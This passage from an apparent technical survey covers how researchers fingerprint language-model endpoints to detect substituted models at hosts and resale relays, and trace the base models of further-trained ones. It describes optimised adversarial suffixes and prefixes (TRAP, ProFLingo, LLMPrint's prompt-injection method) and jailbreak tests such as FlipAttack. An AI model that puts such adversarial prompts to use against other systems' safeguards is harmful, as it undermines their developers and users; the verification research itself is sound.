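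Coincidence is a poor explanation for the match between Palmyra X5 and Qwen3. A few of the 13,530 possible pairs among 165 models might match closely by chance, but *Forty Questions* found the same pair with a different set of questions. Each model was the other's nearest neighbour, and Palmyra X5's answers were about ten times as likely per question under Qwen3's profile as under the next candidate's.

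The match is also closer than the usual match between a base model and a version of it that has been trained further. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was at a distance of 0.268 to 0.308 from the nearest DeepSeek models. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models is derived from Llama 3.3 but was closer to Qwen than to any Llama model.

However, Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on disclosure, includes Writer's statement that "Palmyra X5 is not dependent on or derived from any model." Writer also says the model has 456 billion parameters, nearly twice the 235 billion in the Qwen model's name.

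According to SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026), X5 came out in April 2025, but the "2507" in the Qwen model's name stands for July 2025, so the original X5 can't have descended from that Qwen model. Writer may have later replaced the model behind the X5 name, or both models may share an ancestor or training data. Writer says it trained X5 partly on text from an internal model, which could explain some similarity, but probably not such a close match.

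Writer has built some of its models on open models and disclosed their bases. SiliconANGLE reports that the successor, Palmyra X6, is a further-trained GLM-5.2, and Writer said in its Hugging Face announcement that the bases of its small Palmyra-mini models use the Qwen architecture.

A mix-up between hosts on OpenRouter is unlikely, because OpenRouter's *Writer* lists only one provider for X5, though that provider could still be serving the wrong model. Hidden text in the prompt is another possible explanation, since a one-line question to X5 was billed as 243 tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. But that text would have to make X5's answers match Qwen3's by accident.

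Saved answers from before July 2025 would help a lot, because if X5 already answered like this in April, the July version of Qwen can't be the source. Token counts on a few dozen varied texts could show whether the two models share a tokenizer, and KBF's obscure facts could show whether they have the same factual knowledge. The strongest evidence would be an independent comparison of the weights, which needs Writer's cooperation.

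### When two providers of one model disagree

The survey also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. The median distance was 0.227, and ten pairs (29%) were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The typical distance between different models is 0.463, so the survey overstates this result when it describes it as a larger difference than two distinct models typically have. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own endpoint were 0.392 apart. The largest gap, 0.716, was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

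The innocent explanations for the Llama endpoints apply here too, as do updated weights and different reasoning settings. A service might also replay stored answers to save money, which would make a model look unnaturally consistent. The survey's check for repeated answers that arrived almost instantly found no sign of this.

*Forty Questions* better shows how often such differences mean that an endpoint is serving another model. Of the 96 endpoints in its audit, 22 differed from other hosts of the same model, but 18 of the 22 still matched the advertised model better than any other. Reasoning was one cause of the differences. Eleven endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99% of calls, while three never did.

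Each of the other four endpoints best matched a model other than the one advertised. One was consistent with the advertised model with reasoning turned off, and two remained unresolved. The fourth, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was almost certainly running Gemma 4. Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates, the endpoint identified itself as Gemma 4, and its token counts matched Gemma 4's on every message. This evidence doesn't show whether the provider swapped the model deliberately or made a configuration mistake.

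The same checks could settle many of the survey's ten cases. A tester can set reasoning explicitly and send a system prompt, which on many services replaces the provider's default one. In the audit, one Kimi K2.5 endpoint billed for 19 more tokens than its peers, and the excess fell to one token when the tester sent a system prompt. If two providers' answers agree once their settings match, configuration caused the difference. If one provider's answers and token counts still match a different model, substitution is the likely explanation.

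### Stability Monitor: one endpoint over time

A customer may only want to know whether an endpoint has changed since last week. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that collects 800 answers of a few tokens each at regular intervals and compares them with an earlier batch.

Like LLMmap, it uses an embedding model to compare answers. It then calculates the energy distance between the batches:

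energy distance = 2 × average distance between an old and a new answer − average distance between two old answers − average distance between two new answers.

Stability Monitor adds this up over all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test.

If independent tests with a 5% false positive rate ran every hour, an unchanged endpoint would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. Stability Monitor therefore converts the p-values into e-values, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. E-values are designed for adding up evidence over time, and the system reports a change only when the total passes a fixed threshold.

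Leshin and colleagues tested the method by changing a model on their own server. At the next check, it detected each switch to a new model family, a new version, 8-bit quantization or different serving software. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

In November 2025, it reported a change in DeepInfra's commercial endpoint for Kimi K2 after nearly every check, and none in the endpoint run by Moonshot, the developer. In December it flagged Parasail, which confirmed moving to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, so the change was real but was not a model substitution.

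*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, B3IT. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, and sends them at the lowest possible temperature. Suppose a small change to the weights shifts the probabilities at temperature 1 from 50% each to 51% and 49%. A tester would need thousands of answers to notice this at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.01 the same change makes the split about 98% to 2%.

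Each check needs only 15 requests, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. But the tester has to find new prompts for every endpoint, and Chauvin and colleagues found suitable ones for only 78% of the 131 they searched.

They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, a redirection from Mistral-7B to a newer 14-billion-parameter model.

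### FLIPS: identifying a single deployment

*FLIPS* tries to detect the system prompt and temperature, which most fingerprinting methods are designed to ignore. A regulator who has tested a chatbot for safety may want to know whether the same deployment is still running, not just the same weights.

FLIPS asks the model for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the answer into zeros and ones. The answers can be up to 500 tokens long, so FLIPS isn't a single-token method, but it also relies on models being bad at choosing randomly. It calculates 57 statistics for each sequence, many of them from standard tests of random number generators, and a classifier matches them to known deployments.

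The benchmark had 237 deployments of 25 models, with different temperatures, system prompts and levels of precision, and some versions with refusals removed. With 32 queries, FLIPS picked the right deployment 77% of the time, compared with at most 33% for a version of LLMmap trained on the same deployments. It almost always identified the underlying model, and most of its mistakes came from confusing deployments of the same model that had different system prompts or precision.

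Building the reference collection took about 300 queries per deployment, or some 71,000 in total. The bigger problem is that FLIPS often fails to recognise when a deployment isn't in the collection. When 10% of deployments were missing, it flagged only 41% of those as unknown, and 77% of the deployments it flagged were actually in the collection. In about nine out of ten cases, a missing deployment differed from its nearest match in the collection by a single setting. FLIPS can therefore help a regulator recognise a deployment already in the collection, but it would often miss a small change to the system prompt.

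## Resold access: what audits of unofficial APIs found

Relays sell access to models such as Claude and GPT without the developers' permission, often at a large discount. Audits published in 2026 found that many relays return different answers from the official endpoints. The best-known audit reported that 45.83% of its fingerprint checks failed. These failures are decent evidence that the relays' endpoints differed from the official ones in some way, but only a few are convincing evidence of a cheaper model.

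### Why relays can be so cheap

Much of the demand for resold access comes from China because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models there. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the customers. According to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026), the resellers advertise openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. One business may run many servers, so these counts don't measure the number of resellers.

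Qian puts the usual price of Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some relays charge much less. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about two US cents per dollar of credit.

Relays can get the genuine model cheaply in many ways, so a 90% discount is not evidence of substitution. They register accounts in bulk to collect free credits, share one flat-rate subscription among many customers, or pay with stolen cards. 华尔街见闻's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, also describes wholesale discounts and employees who quietly resell their company's access. Most of these methods break the developers' rules, and some are fraud, but the customer still gets the advertised model.

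Secretly substituting a cheaper model is another way for a relay to make money at the same price. At the official prices in September 2026, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 6 cents on Claude Opus 5.5 and less than 0.2 cents on Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. A relay that charges 1.2 cents for this request, an 80% discount on Opus, loses 4.8 cents if it buys Opus at the official price and makes about a cent if it uses MiMo instead. If it gets Opus from a pool of free trials, it can make a profit without substituting another model.

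Some operators may also sell their customers' conversations as training data, though Qian couldn't verify this. Such an operator would have a reason to serve the real Claude, because a cheaper model's answers would presumably be worth less.

### Three relays and 24 endpoints

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used scientific papers to find relays, which they call shadow APIs. They started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of those called at least one relay. They then searched GitHub for those relays' addresses and found more code and more relays. The final list had 17 relays, which appeared in 187 papers.

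Zhang and colleagues then tested three of the 17, called A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They chose these three because all were popular, were open to the public and sold every model of interest. Relay E buys from more than 54 suppliers and labels some of its endpoints as distilled or degraded, so the researchers tested only those it labelled as official.

The audit covered 24 endpoints, because three relays each claimed to serve the same eight models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

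The first test was LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to eight fixed questions. Zhang and colleagues added 18 models to LLMmap's original 42 and found the model whose signature was nearest to each endpoint's. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because the nearest model wasn't the advertised one. Three more matched the advertised model, but their distance from it was more than 1.25 times that of the official endpoint.

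The 11 failures are quite different from one another:

| Nearest match | Failures | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B (A and E); GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B (H); DeepSeek-Chat matched Gemma-2-9B (H) |
| A more expensive model from the same developer | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash matched Gemini 2.5 Flash (A and E); GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o (A); GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 (H) |
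| The same model without thinking | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat (A and H) |
| An older version | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat matched DeepSeek-V3-0324 (A) |

Only the four matches to another developer's model look like the fraud that customers worry about. Relays rarely have a reason to replace a cheap model with an expensive one. Relay E sold Gemini 2.0 Flash for $0.07 per million input tokens, while Google charged $0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so E would have lost money by serving 2.5 Flash instead unless it had a very cheap supply. LLMmap may have confused the two closely related models.

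The two DeepSeek-Reasoner cases probably come from the thinking setting. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat were the thinking and non-thinking modes of DeepSeek-V3.2, and both had the same official price per token. A customer who paid for thinking and didn't get it has a fair complaint, but the API may well have run the right weights.

### Where the two methods agreed

The second test was Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same output distribution. Zhang and colleagues used the official endpoints as the reference. They ran the test on all 24 endpoints with AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and with GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Lining up the results with LLMmap's 11 failures gives:

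| Questions | Both methods flagged | Only LLMmap flagged | Only Model Equality Testing flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| GPQA | 10 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The two methods use different questions and different mathematics, so their agreement on AIME makes it unlikely that most of the 11 failures were random errors. But a hidden system prompt or a changed setting can cause errors in both methods at once, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the unofficial APIs behave differently from the official ones than that they use a substitute model.

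Most of the disagreement was on GPQA, where Model Equality Testing also flagged six endpoints that LLMmap had matched to the right model. This would be expected if some relays served the right model in an unusual configuration, because Model Equality Testing reacts to any change in the answers.

### Losses on medical, mathematical and safety questions

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much worse the relays' answers were. Some of the largest losses were at endpoints that LLMmap had matched correctly:

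| Advertised model | Questions | Loss in percentage points | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedQA (medicine) | About 47 at all three relays | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LegalBench (law) | 40 to 43 at all three relays | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 40 at relay A | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | AIME 2025 | 39 at relay A | DeepSeek-Chat |
| GPT-5 | AIME 2025 | 2 to 8 at relays A and E | GLM-4-9B |

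On MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% of questions right through the official API, while the three relays averaged 36.95%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays turned off the model's thinking or cut it short to save money. The relays' scores were so similar that a shared cause seems likely, perhaps a common supplier or a setting that was lost when the relays translated requests into Google's format.

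A relay can pass these tests and still perform worse than the official endpoint, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did at relay A. Its LLMmap distance matched the official endpoint's, and Model Equality Testing found no difference on AIME. Yet it scored 40 percentage points lower on those same problems, equivalent to 12 of 30. Its token use also varied much less than the official endpoint's, which would fit a limit on how long the model could think.

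Benchmark scores can't prove that a relay serves the advertised model either. Relay H's GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, so Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B separately. It scored 42.9% on GPQA, almost the same as the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%, so a customer who checked the relay with GPQA alone would not have noticed a difference. On AIME it scored only 3.3%, compared with 14.4% for the official model.

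Zhang and colleagues tested safety with several jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests, and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Scores on the relays were sometimes lower than on the official endpoint and sometimes higher. Under a jailbreak called FlipAttack, which reverses the text of the request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on the official endpoint and about 0.67 on the relays, so a researcher who used a relay would have underestimated the risk. Under another jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher at relay A, with 0.04 compared with 0.02 on the official endpoint.

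### What the 45.83% means

The 45.83% failure rate is 11 of 24 endpoints at three relays. Relay A failed on five of its eight models, H on four and E on two. Endpoints at the same relay may share suppliers and software, so the effective sample size is closer to three than to 24. Zhang and colleagues tested only these three relays and say their results don't extend to the other 14, although Qian describes the audit as covering 17. The audit also rates 11 of the 24 endpoints as "high risk" on four kinds of evidence, but only nine of these are among the 11 that failed.

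The false positive rate matters even more. Zhang and colleagues measured it on endpoints they set up themselves, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, and Model Equality Testing 4.67%. If 24 endpoints were all honest, a 3% rate would produce fewer than one failure on average, so 11 failures would be very strong evidence that some were not.

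But this check varied only the model. Every substitute was on LLMmap's list, and none of the endpoints had the hidden prompts or unusual settings of a real relay. When Fang and colleagues adapted LLMmap for the same purpose, it wrongly flagged five of 16 commercial endpoints that served the advertised model. At that rate, 24 such endpoints would produce seven or eight failures on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten. This audit's true false-alarm rate is unknown and could be anywhere between the rates found in the two tests.

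Newer models are also a problem for LLMmap. Pasquini and colleagues chose its questions using models from 2024 and earlier, and most models on the extended list were also from that period. The newest Claude on the list was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If an endpoint ran a model that wasn't on the list, LLMmap would still give it the name of one that was.

Relays A and E, which were sold as GPT-5, probably weren't running GLM-4-9B, although it was their nearest match. They were 20.9 and 23.5 away from its signature, while the official endpoint was 13.1 away from the GPT-5 signature. GLM-4-9B is also a small open model, and Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, got only 3.3% on AIME. If A and E had used GLM-4-9B for the AIME problems, their scores would have fallen by far more than 2 to 8 points. Model Equality Testing did flag both relays on AIME, so they differed from the official endpoint in some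 way, but a hidden prompt, less thinking or a strong model missing from the list would each fit the results better than GLM-4-9B.

Relay H's GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger case. LLMmap matched it to a cheaper model, Model Equality Testing rejected it on both sets of questions, and its AIME score fell sharply, as would be expected if the model were Qwen2.5-7B. Relay H charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini.

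Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch like this a "deceptive model claim", but add that the term doesn't establish what the operator intended. The safest reading of the 45.83% figure is that LLMmap couldn't confirm that share of endpoints at three popular relays.

### Hidden prompts in a later audit

In a May 2026 field study, Fang and colleagues also found differences, flagging seven of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Most of the seven were advertised as serving expensive proprietary models.

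In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked factual and reasoning questions that the official model usually gets right and cheaper models often miss. Seven of the ten low-priced relays scored significantly differently from the official endpoint, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that cheap relays are worse. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and accuracy.

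Wu and colleagues retested almost all the relays 11 to 18 days later. Six were different both times, three only the first time, and two only the second. An audit can therefore go out of date within weeks.

The audit also found signs of hidden prompts. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint. For one request that OpenAI counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported 4,416, 4,416 and 4,418 tokens, with exactly 4,224 listed as cached in each case. It seems more likely that a shared supplier added the same hidden prompt to all three than that the relay operators made up the numbers.

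At a fourth relay, Claude Opus 5 used about 59,500 extra tokens, and its answers mentioned disabled tools as if it were running inside a programming assistant. This fits Lenhard's account of a market in access extracted from coding products such as Kiro and Antigravity. A relay that gets genuine Claude this way may also pass on the product's long system prompt.

Such prompts can affect accuracy a lot. In an early trial, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about refusals. All five relays with large token surpluses were among the six that differed in both rounds. Their lower scores could come from the prompts, a weaker model or both. Wu and colleagues don't name a replacement model for any relay.

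### A relay test for less than five cents

The multiple-choice test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, from October 2026, is much cheaper. It works as follows:

1. The tester asks the official endpoint five questions, two in Chinese and three in English, 1,000 times each. The tester can store the counts and reuse them.
2. The relay gets each question 50 times. Answers that don't follow the instructions go into a category of their own, since models also differ in how often they do this.
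3. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts.
4. The Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values into one. If it is 0.05 or less, the relay fails.

The chi-squared statistic is

χ² = sum over both endpoints and all answers of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

where the expected counts assume that both endpoints give each answer with the same probability. Suppose the official model chooses "red" 600 times and "blue" 400 times, while the relay chooses "red" 20 times and "blue" 30 times. Pooling the counts gives "red" a probability of 620/1,050, or 59%, so the relay should have chosen it about 29.5 times. Here χ² is 7.9 and the p-value is 0.005. If the other four questions each have a p-value of 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.025, and the relay fails.

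The benchmark covered 16 models from ten families, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested every substitution of one model for another, 240 in all. With 250 requests per audit, the average p-value was below 0.005 for every substitution, even between models of the same family. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 served in place of GLM-5.3.

For the four models with published costs, each audit cost less than five cents, plus a one-time $0.06 to $0.96 to collect the official answers. The test made the right decision on these models more than 99.5% of the time. That figure makes the test look slightly better than it is, because 15 of every 16 cases were substitutions, so a test that flagged every case would be right 94% of the time. A test that is right 99.5% of the time could still wrongly flag up to 8% of the cases without a substitution.

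The method can also identify the substitute. Like the score in *Forty Questions*, it favours the candidate most likely to give the relay's answers. In simulations, this was right 63% of the time with one answer per question, 98% with five, 99.9% with ten, and essentially every time with 30 or 50.

These simulations drew the relay's answers from the same stored data used to describe the candidate models, so nothing could change between collecting the official answers and testing the relay. The right model was also always among the 15 candidates, which someone testing a real relay can't assume.

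Its main weakness is that it can fail a genuine model whose prompt or settings have changed. The October test included 26 such changes on endpoints that still served the advertised model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit. DeepSeek Flash almost never passed after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after large changes, such as a long but neutral context. Many relays with hidden prompts like those in Wu and colleagues' audit would therefore fail even if they served the genuine model.

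When a relay fails an audit, the tester can learn more by running the same test against the best-matching candidate. If the relay differs from the advertised model but not from a cheaper one, substitution is the likely explanation, because a hidden prompt would have to make the genuine model answer like the cheaper one on all five questions. If the relay matches no candidate, the cause could still be a hidden prompt, a changed setting or an unlisted model.

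## Cursor's Composer 2: finding the base of a further-trained model

A model that isn't on any tester's list may have been trained from one that is. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning at launch that it was trained from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users found out within about a day from a model name in the product's traffic, not from tests of its answers. Methods that use queries to trace a model's lineage can work well after light further training, but Composer 2 had a great deal of further training.

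### A model name in the API traffic

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's launch post of 19 March called the model "frontier-level" at coding and credited its gains to the company's first continued pretraining run. Continued pretraining means training an existing model on a large amount of new text, so the phrase implied that there was a base model. The post didn't name it, and a reader could easily have assumed that it was Cursor's own.

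Developers then found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the API responses behind the product, according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). The first part is clearly Kimi K2.5, with "p" for "point". "rl" probably stands for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. "fast" matches the faster variant that Cursor offered as the default, and "0317" may be March 17, two days before the launch.

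The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, while eWeek and Huxiu credit users and developers. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Moonshot's employees could have investigated after seeing the users' posts.

Moonshot replied on 20 March with a post, quoted by Willison (2026), congratulating Cursor and confirming that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation. Moonshot added that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts training and runs models for others. Cursor therefore had permission to use the model, and the complaint against it was about disclosure. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss".

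According to eWeek, Cursor executive Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute on further training as Moonshot had used on the original. The Decoder describes the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would make the base's share of the total even smaller once reinforcement learning is included.

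Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, as the base model. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor trained the model further on a large mix of data, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions, updating all of the model's parameters.

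This name was much stronger evidence than most model names in API responses, because Cursor had no obvious reason to label its own model "Kimi". Both companies then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on a Kimi model.

The tokenizer could be a second sign. Developers usually keep the base model's tokenizer during further training, because with a new one the model would have to relearn what its tokens mean. If Composer 2's token counts matched Kimi K2.5's on many varied texts, that would suggest its base is from the Kimi family, but as with Ox Alpha, it wouldn't show which model in the family it is.

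### Bases that public specifications and files gave away

When a company publishes its model's specifications or files, outsiders may be able to identify the base model without any queries. Huxiu describes two such cases from 2026. In one, HUMAIN, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released HUMAIN M3 on 2 September as a "100% Saudi Model". It had 428 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time, the same numbers as MiniMax M3 from the Chinese developer MiniMax. After commenters questioned the claim, Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced the model, confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax M3.

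The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March, two days before Composer 2. Within hours, developers opened the Rakuten model's configuration file, which loading software reads to set up the model, and found the model type listed as "deepseek_v3". Rakuten had also replaced DeepSeek's licence file with its own licence. It later added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

The removed licence and the later notice matter because a model type only describes an architecture, and anyone can train new weights in a published architecture. For example, Thinking Machines, an American AI company, credits DeepSeek-V3 for the architecture of its Inkling model. Huxiu is less careful about the difference between architecture and weights. Its article treats a model from Sarvam AI, an Indian company, as DeepSeek's because the model uses two techniques associated with DeepSeek. Sarvam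 said it had trained the model from scratch. Sarvam's chief executive acknowledged admiring and learning from DeepSeek, but that isn't an admission that Sarvam copied any weights.

Comparing the models' weights would usually settle such a dispute. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that weight-comparison methods are nearly perfect at telling a model's descendants from independently trained models. But users of a hosted product like Composer 2 can't see its weights.

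### TRAP: a suffix that forces one number

Several query-based methods look for prompts that make the original model do something odd, then check whether the suspect model does the same. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) asks for a random number and adds apparently meaningless text that makes one particular model give a preset answer.

1. The tester picks a random target, such as 4713, and writes a prompt asking for a random string of four digits.
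2. The tester adds a suffix of random tokens. Using the original model's weights, a search program calculates which replacement tokens would make 4713 more likely, tries some of them and keeps the best.
3. The program repeats this for 1,500 steps. It excludes digits and number words, because otherwise the suffix could simply contain the answer and any model could read it.
4. The tester sends the finished prompt to the suspect model and checks whether it answers 4713.

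An unrelated model that chose at random would give the preset four-digit number once in 10,000 tries. In tests on three small models, the original model gave its preset number at least 95% of the time, while other models gave it at most 0.2% of the time. Some system prompts made the method less reliable.

TRAP checks whether the suspect is exactly the same model. Its long search fits the suffix so closely to one set of weights that false matches are rare, but further training can easily break the link between prompt and answer, which Gubri and colleagues describe as fragile. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) also says that TRAP's design misses fine-tuned descendants.

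### ProFLingo: wrong answers that descendants inherit

*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar search, designed to recognise a model's descendants. The method puts a meaningless prefix before an easy question so that the original model gives a preset wrong answer, such as "north" to "Where does the sun rise?" The search optimises each prefix under two chat formats at once, because a descendant may use a new one, and builds it only from word fragments so that it carries little meaning for other models.

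The test uses 50 such questions. One wrong answer proves little, so the tester compares how often the tested model gives the preset answers with how often unrelated models do. The test also requires the original model's weights, and each prefix took about 1.5 hours to make on one GPU.

| Model tested | Relation to the original | Preset answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B | 58% |
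| Llama-2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B by Meta itself | 18% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | Reputedly from Llama 2, after very long further training | 6% |
| Highest-scoring unrelated models | None | 4% |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1 by Mistral itself | 14% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Same developer, but not fine-tuned from v0.1 | 70% |

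All 16 fine-tuned models scored at least 14%, and no unrelated model scored above 4%, so the method separated the two groups completely. The two lowest scores among the fine-tuned models came from the developers' own chat versions. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because the developers can afford much more intensive training than anyone else.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B themselves to see how quickly the fingerprint would fade. The share of preset answers fell from 96% to 62% after 800 examples. It then fell more slowly, with a low of 24% over 240,000 examples, which is well above the share for any unrelated model.

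### Prompt injection: 300 choices between two words

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, presents a method called LLMPrint. It checks which of two words the suspect model is more likely to produce, for about 300 pairs, so the model doesn't need to reproduce a whole answer.

Each prompt tells the model to output a random word from its vocabulary, followed by an optimised suffix. Let a be the original model's score for one word in the pair and b its score for the other, before the model turns its scores into probabilities. The search looks for the suffix with the lowest value of

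−log σ(a − b) + α × |a − b| + β × max(0, log(sum of eᶻ over all other tokens) − a),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), z is another token's score, and α and β are weights. The first term makes the model prefer the first word, and the second keeps the preference small. The third stops other words from crowding out the pair, because a preference between two words that the model almost never uses would be hard to measure and easy to disturb.

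A small preference seems like an odd thing to rely on, since B3IT uses near-ties precisely because slight changes to a model upset them. LLMPrint can tolerate many of these changes because it counts agreement over the whole set. It calculates

agreement = pairs on which the suspect has the original's preference / all pairs,

and sets the threshold at μ + zσ, where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the agreement among known unrelated models, and z is a number that the tester chooses. If unrelated models agreed on 60% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of four points, then z = 3 would put the threshold at 72%.

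The tester needs the original model's weights to build the prompts, and building them took about 60 GPU-hours for Llama-3-8B. If the suspect model's API returns log-probabilities, 300 queries are enough. Otherwise the tester has to send each prompt about 100 times, or 30,000 queries in total.

Hu and colleagues tested 463 further-trained models and 230 quantized ones that other people had published. Using only text output, LLMPrint recognised between 87% and 96% of the further-trained descendants, depending on the base, with a false positive rate of at most 1.5%. They also compared it with older methods on descendants of Llama-3-8B:

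| Method | Further-trained descendants recognised | Unrelated models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLMPrint | 94.4% | 0% |
| LLMmap | 78.9% | 8.2% |
| TRAP | 59.6% | 50.0% |

This is a bit unfair to TRAP, whose false positive rate was tiny in its own tests. The 50% may be because few descendants still give the preset answer, so a tester who wants to catch them has to accept very weak matches, and many unrelated models then pass too.

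LLMPrint still worked when Hu and colleagues used only words that were single tokens in both Llama's and Mistral's tokenizers, so it did not rely only on differences between their tokenizers. The descendants it missed were often much worse than their base models at general tasks. For Mistral-7B, the missed models scored about 20% lower on common benchmarks.

### ZeroPrint: how answers shift when a prompt changes

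A tester can't use any of these three methods on a closed model, because nobody outside the developer has its weights. *Reading Between the Lines* presents ZeroPrint, which needs only queries to both models. It measures how much a model's answer changes when the prompt changes slightly.

1. The tester takes two unfinished pieces of code and asks both models to complete them.
2. For each prompt, the tester makes four variants by replacing some words with words of similar meaning.
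3. Each model gets all ten prompts 20 times, for a total of 200 queries. The tester converts the prompts and answers to numbers with an embedding model, as LLMmap does, and averages the 20 answers to each prompt.
4. For each variant, the tester subtracts the numbers for the original prompt and answer. This gives the change in the prompt, Δx, and the change in the answer, Δy.
5. The tester finds a table of numbers J that predicts one from the other, by minimising

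sum over variants of |Δy − J Δx|² + α × (sum of the squared entries of J).

The second part of the formula keeps the entries small, which helps because four variants are far too few to determine a large table. The tester averages the tables from the two prompts to get each model's fingerprint, then calculates how strongly the two fingerprints correlate.

The argument for this approach is that a model's answer loses information about its weights as the calculation passes through many layers, while the rate at which the answer changes preserves more of it. The paper proves this for a single simplified unit of a neural network, under an approximation. The proof is a reason to try the approach, but it doesn't show that ten prompts can recover much of the information from a full-sized model.

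### How well lineage methods do on a shared benchmark

In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built LeaFBench, a set of 149 models and deployments, from seven base models using 13 kinds of modification. These include fine-tuning, model merging and quantization, which change the weights, as well as system prompts and retrieval, which don't.

*Reading Between the Lines* used it to compare ZeroPrint with other methods. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method scores a related pair of models as more similar than an unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

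| Method | Access to the original | AUC | Related pairs recognised at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internals of both models | 0.896 | 63.4% |
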